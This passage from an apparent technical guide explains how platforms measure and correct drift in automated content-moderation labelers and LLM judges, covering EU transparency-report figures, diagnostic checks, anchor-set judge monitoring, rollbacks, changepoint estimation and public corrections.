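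The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which has applied since July 2025, specifies the indicators that the Act leaves open. For each moderation system, a platform must report accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity), and explain its choice of indicators. It must publish the report within two months of the end of the reporting period and keep it, along with any corrected versions, available for at least five years.

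The regulation sets no minimum score. It also asks for recall "for automatically removed content", which is hard to interpret because recall depends on the violations the system did not remove.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below come from their paper. The last is a calculation from those figures. If all three describe the same items, with p for precision and r for recall, the share of violating items is

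θ = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2r + r/p).

For the example platform, this gives the correct 5%.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
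| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Pinterest and X probably measured their systems on a selection made up mostly of violations, since it is implausible that three-quarters of all posts on either platform break the rules. Facebook's and YouTube's figures for user content look more like results from ordinary posts. Snapchat's three figures cannot describe the same items, because a system with that precision and recall would be at least about 89% accurate. Some platforms may have averaged several systems, which would also distort the calculation.

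The reported figures therefore cannot show which platform moderates best. TikTok's recall of 93.8% may come from an easier test than Facebook's 52%. YouTube's moderation of user content is 98.9% accurate by its own figures, but it catches only about one violation in 670.

The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

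A six-month figure can also hide a change in the labeler. If the example labeler has a sensitivity of 90% for three months and 75% for the next three, the platform reports a recall of 82.5%, which describes neither period. If the platform keeps good version records, it can calculate both figures and explain the difference in the template's context field.

The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, must consider a detection technology's accuracy before recommending it to platforms. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse. The announcement gives no minimum accuracy. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such recommendations to a broader range of harms.

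## Finding the cause of an alarm and correcting past labels

An alarm means the labeler and the reviewers disagree more than they used to. The cause may be a change in the labeler, the content, the reviewers or the policy, or it may be chance. If a team accepts one false alarm a year and its labeler has two real drops a year, a third of its alarms will be false. So the team needs to find the cause before it rewrites a prompt or corrects published figures.

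### Five checks

The team should first look at its records. A recent change of model, prompt or policy, or a jump in unreadable outputs, may explain the alarm at once. If not, five checks can narrow down the cause. The first two need no new human labels and take minutes, so they come first:

1. Relabel the same posts with the current and the stored version of the labeler.
2. Run the current labeler on the anchor set.
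3. Compare the mix of content before and after the drop.
4. Have experts re-review the posts on which the labeler and the reviewers disagree.
5. Check the reviewers' answers on repeated posts.

For the first check, the team takes reviewed posts from before and after the drop and runs both versions of the labeler on all of them. The table shows the sensitivity the team would find on the example platform.

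| What changed | Stored version, old posts | Current version, old posts | Stored version, new posts | Current version, new posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 90% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Content | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 90% | 81% | 82.5% | 75% |

In the last row, a new kind of post makes up an eighth of violations, and both versions catch 30% of it. The current version also catches only 81% of the older kinds. The new kind of post and the current version's lower catch rate on older kinds each cause about half of the drop.

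A few dozen old posts are enough to show whether the labeler has changed. Suppose an unchanged labeler is rerun on 40 violating posts and, on average, misses 1% that it caught the first time. If the team treats three or more newly missed posts as a sign of change, an unchanged labeler will cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time, and the team will detect the 15-point drop about 95% of the time. If the provider has already replaced the old model, the team can still compare the current labels on old posts with the stored ones.

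The rerun has to use the same route and settings as live work. One of the 2025 bugs at Anthropic appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. In 2026, two unrelated experiments at the company made another bug hard to reproduce. A rerun can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If a routing error affects 0.8% of requests at random, a single run of 66 anchor items has a 59% chance of missing it.

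The anchor set also provides expert labels and a history of earlier runs. If labels on old posts have changed but the anchor results have not, the change probably affects content that the anchor set barely covers.

To compare the content mix, the team looks at the shares of languages, topics and post ages, then at the labeler's error rates within each group. Without this step, a change in the reviewers can look like a change in content. If reviewers have become stricter, both versions of the labeler seem to do worse on new posts, but the content mix stays the same.

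The experts can then tell whose labels are wrong. In the earlier example of reviewers who started calling 1% of permitted posts violating, the labeler appears to miss 288 violations a day, but experts would find that 188 of these posts (65%) are permitted. As in routine adjudication, the experts should also see a random sample of agreements. Repeated posts show whether the reviewers' answers have shifted in one direction.

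| Old posts and anchor set, relabeled now | Content mix | Experts' decisions on disagreements | Reviewers on repeated posts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Same | Labeler wrong | Stable | Model, prompt or serving software |
| Same | Changed | Labeler wrong | Stable | New content |
| Same | Same | Reviewers wrong | Shifted one way | Reviewers |
| Same | Same | Experts disagree with one another | Changes in both directions | Unclear policy |
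| Worse | Changed | Labeler wrong | Stable | Labeler and content |
| Worse | Same | Both wrong on many posts | Shifted one way | Labeler and reviewers |
| Same | Same | Labeler wrong | Stable | Fault in some live requests, or new meanings in familiar-looking posts |
| Same | Same | Usual mix of errors | Stable | Probably a false alarm |

When several faults overlap, an overall average can hide all of them. Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected different models on different dates. One bug, which occurred only on Anthropic's own service, corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. Another, a routing error, was far rarer on Amazon Bedrock, where it never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A team with a similar problem should split its errors by model version, provider, date and type of request before looking for a single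 cause.

### Has the judge changed, or the system?

*Who Drifted* turns the anchor check into a rule for LLM judges that score an AI system. One monitor tracks the scores of the system's new outputs and raises an alarm when they fall. A second tracks the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores on fixed anchor items. A change in the system cannot alter the anchor items or their human scores, so apart from false alarms, a shift in this difference suggests that the judge has changed.

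A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so the system monitor may raise an alarm although the system is fine. It may even do so before the anchor monitor has enough evidence. The rule therefore waits for a set number of items, W, after a system alarm:

- If the anchor alarm comes first, or no more than W items after the system alarm, the verdict is "judge".
- If W items pass without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system".
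- If neither monitor raises an alarm, there is no verdict.

If the window is 300 items and the system alarm fires at item 700, an anchor alarm at item 900 makes the verdict "judge". An anchor alarm at item 1,050 comes too late, so the verdict is "system".

The study tested the rule in the simulated streams described earlier. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge" after the judge had changed.

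| Change to the judge | Anchor items and checks | Window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient version | 200, every 5 items | Any | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, every 5 items | 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, every 5 items | 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, every 5 items | 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
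| Artificial shift | 200, every 5 items | 50 | 120 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
| Artificial shift | 50, every 20 items | 50 | 22 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

The rule never blamed the system for the version change, but this is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. The new version was more lenient, and a lenient judge cannot trigger a monitor that looks only for falling scores. In the ten runs that failed, neither monitor raised an alarm. (The earlier comparison of detectors gave 97% for the chatbot answers, probably because it did not count two alarms that came before the change.)

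The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowers the scores of new outputs. With the longest window, the rule gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. On summaries, where the prompt changed scores more, it was right in all 120. But the system had also got worse in half of these runs, and the study counts a verdict of "judge" as correct there too, so a team that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss a real fault.

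In the last row, anchor evidence arrived too slowly. With 50 anchor items and one check every 20 items, the anchor monitor typically needed more than 400 items to detect the artificial shift, compared with 120 to 140 for the larger set. The rule therefore attributed the alarm to the system in 98 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and 112 of 120 on summaries.

A longer window delayed the verdict but did not make the rule worse at recognising real system faults. At every window length, the rule correctly identified 41 of 60 faults on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries, and wrongly attributed two faults in each collection to the judge.

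Rescoring all 200 anchor items as soon as the system monitor raises an alarm is often simpler than waiting, and it costs about 31 cents at the study's prices. A team can then compare the new scores with the stored ones. The window matters most when anchor checks are expensive or the change is too small to show in one run.

The method has three main limits. Like any gold labels, the anchor labels need refreshing when the standard changes. The anchor monitor combines all topics, so it is slow to detect a change in only one. When both monitors raise an alarm within the window, the verdict is always "judge", even if the system has also got worse. To check for this, the team should rescore the recent outputs with the judge once it is working again.

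On a content platform, automated labelers classify posts rather than a system's behavior. If measured prevalence rises while the anchor results stay the same, the posts have probably changed.

### Pinterest's response to a suspicious rise

Pinterest measures rare violations, so labeling errors usually make its figures too high. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat an unusual rise as suspect until they have checked it:

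1. They run the labeler again on the same sampled posts.
2. Policy experts review the positive labels that affect the estimate most.
3. If the experts confirm that the labeler is biased, the team estimates its sensitivity and false positive rate again.
4. The team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the new rates and recalculates the affected days.

The second step works because a few posts can cause most of a rise. Under Pinterest's usual sampling, a post's final weight is roughly 1 divided by its risk score, so a positive with a score of 0.01 counts 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. Suppose the weights in a day's sample total 40,000 and the positives account for 40 of that, a prevalence of 0.10%. Two more positives with a weight of 10 each would raise it to 0.15%. If experts find that both posts are permitted, the rise disappears. To find days like this, Pinterest's software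 repeatedly resamples the day's posts and recalculates the estimate.

The first step can reveal a temporary fault, but not a change that came before the original labels, because the rerun repeats the same mistakes. The team also needs to rerun the stored version or relabel older posts.

Correcting only the posts that experts reviewed would create a new bias, because days whose figures looked too high would lose some false positives while ordinary days kept all of theirs. Applying new error rates to the whole affected period avoids this.

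The procedure is designed for rises in the measured figure, but the figure falls when the labeler loses sensitivity, as it did on the example platform, from 5.45% to 4.70%. After a fall, experts should concentrate on posts the labeler left unmarked.

Experts separately review popular posts that the labeler marks day after day. They decide whether each post reveals an unclear rule, a new threat or a labeling mistake. An unclear rule leads to a clearer policy and prompt, a new threat leads to enforcement and monitoring, and a mistake leads to a new gold-set item and a better prompt.

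### Pausing the labeler or returning to an earlier version

Whether to pause depends on which errors have increased. If the example labeler's false positive rate rises to 3% and the platform removes marked posts automatically, it should stop the removals at once and have people check the marked posts, about 1,470 a day. If sensitivity has fallen to 75% instead, pausing would make matters worse, because the platform would catch only the violations that people found without the labeler.

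If the labels serve only to measure prevalence, the platform can keep the labeler running and mark the results as provisional.

Returning to an earlier version makes sense when the first two checks point to the labeler and the old version still does well on the anchor set. The team needs less evidence to roll back than to adopt a new version, because a rollback is easy to reverse. In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back a suspect change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault on that model.

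An old version can still fail if the software around it has changed. In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround from December 2024 because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. A team should therefore test the exact combination of model, prompt and software it plans to restore.

If several prompt edits went live together, the team can find the harmful one by removing them one at a time and testing each resulting prompt on the same items. Anthropic used this method in April 2026 on the instructions for Claude Code.

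If new content caused the alarm, the platform needs a narrow prompt change instead, or it can send posts of the new kind to human reviewers until a better prompt is ready.

After any repair, the team should confirm the result on about 800 new random posts, the sample size already calculated for a 15-point drop, and then restart the CUSUM at zero.

### When the fault began

If the team changed the labeler, the version records give the date. If a provider changed it, the stored anchor results show the first run in which the labels differed.

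A more precise method is to relabel each day's stored posts with the restored version and count the labels that differ from the originals. If reruns normally change 40 of 20,000 labels, a 15-point loss of sensitivity raises the count to about 190 on the first bad day. This requires no human reviews, but it works only when the labeler itself has changed.

Otherwise, the team has to estimate the date from human reviews. A simple estimate from a CUSUM is the date of the first violating post after the total was last at zero. In the earlier example with 13 posts, that post is the second one.

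A single estimate of when the degradation began can be badly wrong, so *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) calculates a range of possible starting points. Its method works with any detector. It tests each point before the alarm and rejects it if the results just before it already look degraded or those after it still look healthy. The remaining points form a confidence set.

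In one simulation, the average of the observations rose by one standard deviation, and a CUSUM raised an alarm about 13 observations later. Sets designed to contain the true starting point of the change at least 90% of the time did so in 91% to 95% of cases, and included 9 to 12 points on average. This was the easiest case, since the method was given the distributions before and after the change. When it was given only broad limits for both, the sets included about 15 to 24 points.

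A yes-or-no review gives less information than an observation in that simulation does. By a rough calculation, the best-case range for the example platform would be 50 to 65 violating posts, which would take 10 to 13 days to find at 100 reviews a day.

The confidence level applies only if the alarm was real. Saha and Ramdas prove that no method can guarantee that level unconditionally for a detector that is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The team should therefore confirm the drop before estimating when it began.

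### Which labels to redo

Medical laboratories have a similar problem when a control sample gives a bad result. A US rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Standard* requires them to evaluate every patient result from the failed run and all those since the last acceptable run. They do not always have to repeat every test, however. Westgard QC's *Questions on Patient re-testing after being out-of-control* notes that another laboratory standard calls for re-examining only "relevant" patient samples.

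A labeling team can follow the same principle and check everything labeled since the labeler last passed a test, then redo the labels that the fault could have affected. That test has to be one that could have detected the fault. A check of 100 random posts, for example, is too weak.

Suppose the drop on the example platform lasted ten days. The team can run the restored version on all 200,000 posts from that period and have people check the labels that change. If the restored version catches every violation the degraded one caught, it will find about 1,500 more. It will still miss about 1,000, because its normal sensitivity is 90%.

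For a published total, relabeling the stored posts with the old version is usually better than applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. Relabeling returns measured prevalence to 5.45%, which is comparable with the figures from before the fault. The correction gives (4.70% − 1%) / (75% − 1%), or 5%, which is the true prevalence. But if the error rates come from only 800 reviews, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.65 points, more than twice the 0.30-point error it corrects. The same uncertainty affects all ten days, so averaging them does not reduce it. The correction is still useful when the old version or the posts are no longer available.

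Correcting an average also does not correct individual labels. When *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* converted old scores to the new judge's scale with a single formula, the formula accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores had changed. In the GPT test, a similar conversion still left 19% of proposals with old and new scores on different sides of the cut-off, down from 33%. If each label decides whether a post stays up or a proposal passes, the team has to relabel the items.

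Faulty labels can also affect the models and decisions that relied on them. If another model was trained on the labels, the team may have to retrain it. If the team used the labels to choose which of two AI systems to release, it should rescore both with the same working labeler. It should keep the original labels alongside the new ones, with their dates and versions, so it can explain old decisions.

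If the reviewers caused the alarm, the automated labels may need no correction. The team has to correct the human labels, recalculate the error rates and undo any prompt changes it based on the old rates.

### Telling people who use the data

Users of the data should hear about a confirmed fault before the team finishes correcting it. Anthropic posted updates as it learned more during its 2025 incident. According to its *Model output quality* (2025), it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September and reported ten minutes later that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. It kept monitoring and closed the incident on 17 September with a link to its technical account. In April 2026, it also published the start and end dates of each fault, listed the affected products and reset usage limits for all subscribers.

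Published statistics need a permanent record of corrections. Facebook's *information quality processes for community standards violations metrics* (2019) describes an accounting error that led the company to revise figures for three quarters, and lists the categories it corrected. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now keeps a dated log called *Corrections and adjustments*. In one entry, Meta reports that it had counted some Instagram posts as violent and graphic content, then found that they broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. It moved them to the right category and changed the earlier figures.

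Readers should be told about planned changes too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. With advance notice, readers know that a jump in the figures may come from the new method, but they need results from both methods for the same period to measure that effect.

A useful correction gives the affected dates, the kind and size of the error, and the old and new figures. For the ten-day fault, the example platform could report that its labeler missed about 25% of violations instead of the usual 10%, that the false positive rate did not change, and that the published figure of 4.70% is now 5.45%. It should add that 5.45% is comparable with earlier figures but, like them, is about 0.45 percentage points above the true prevalence.
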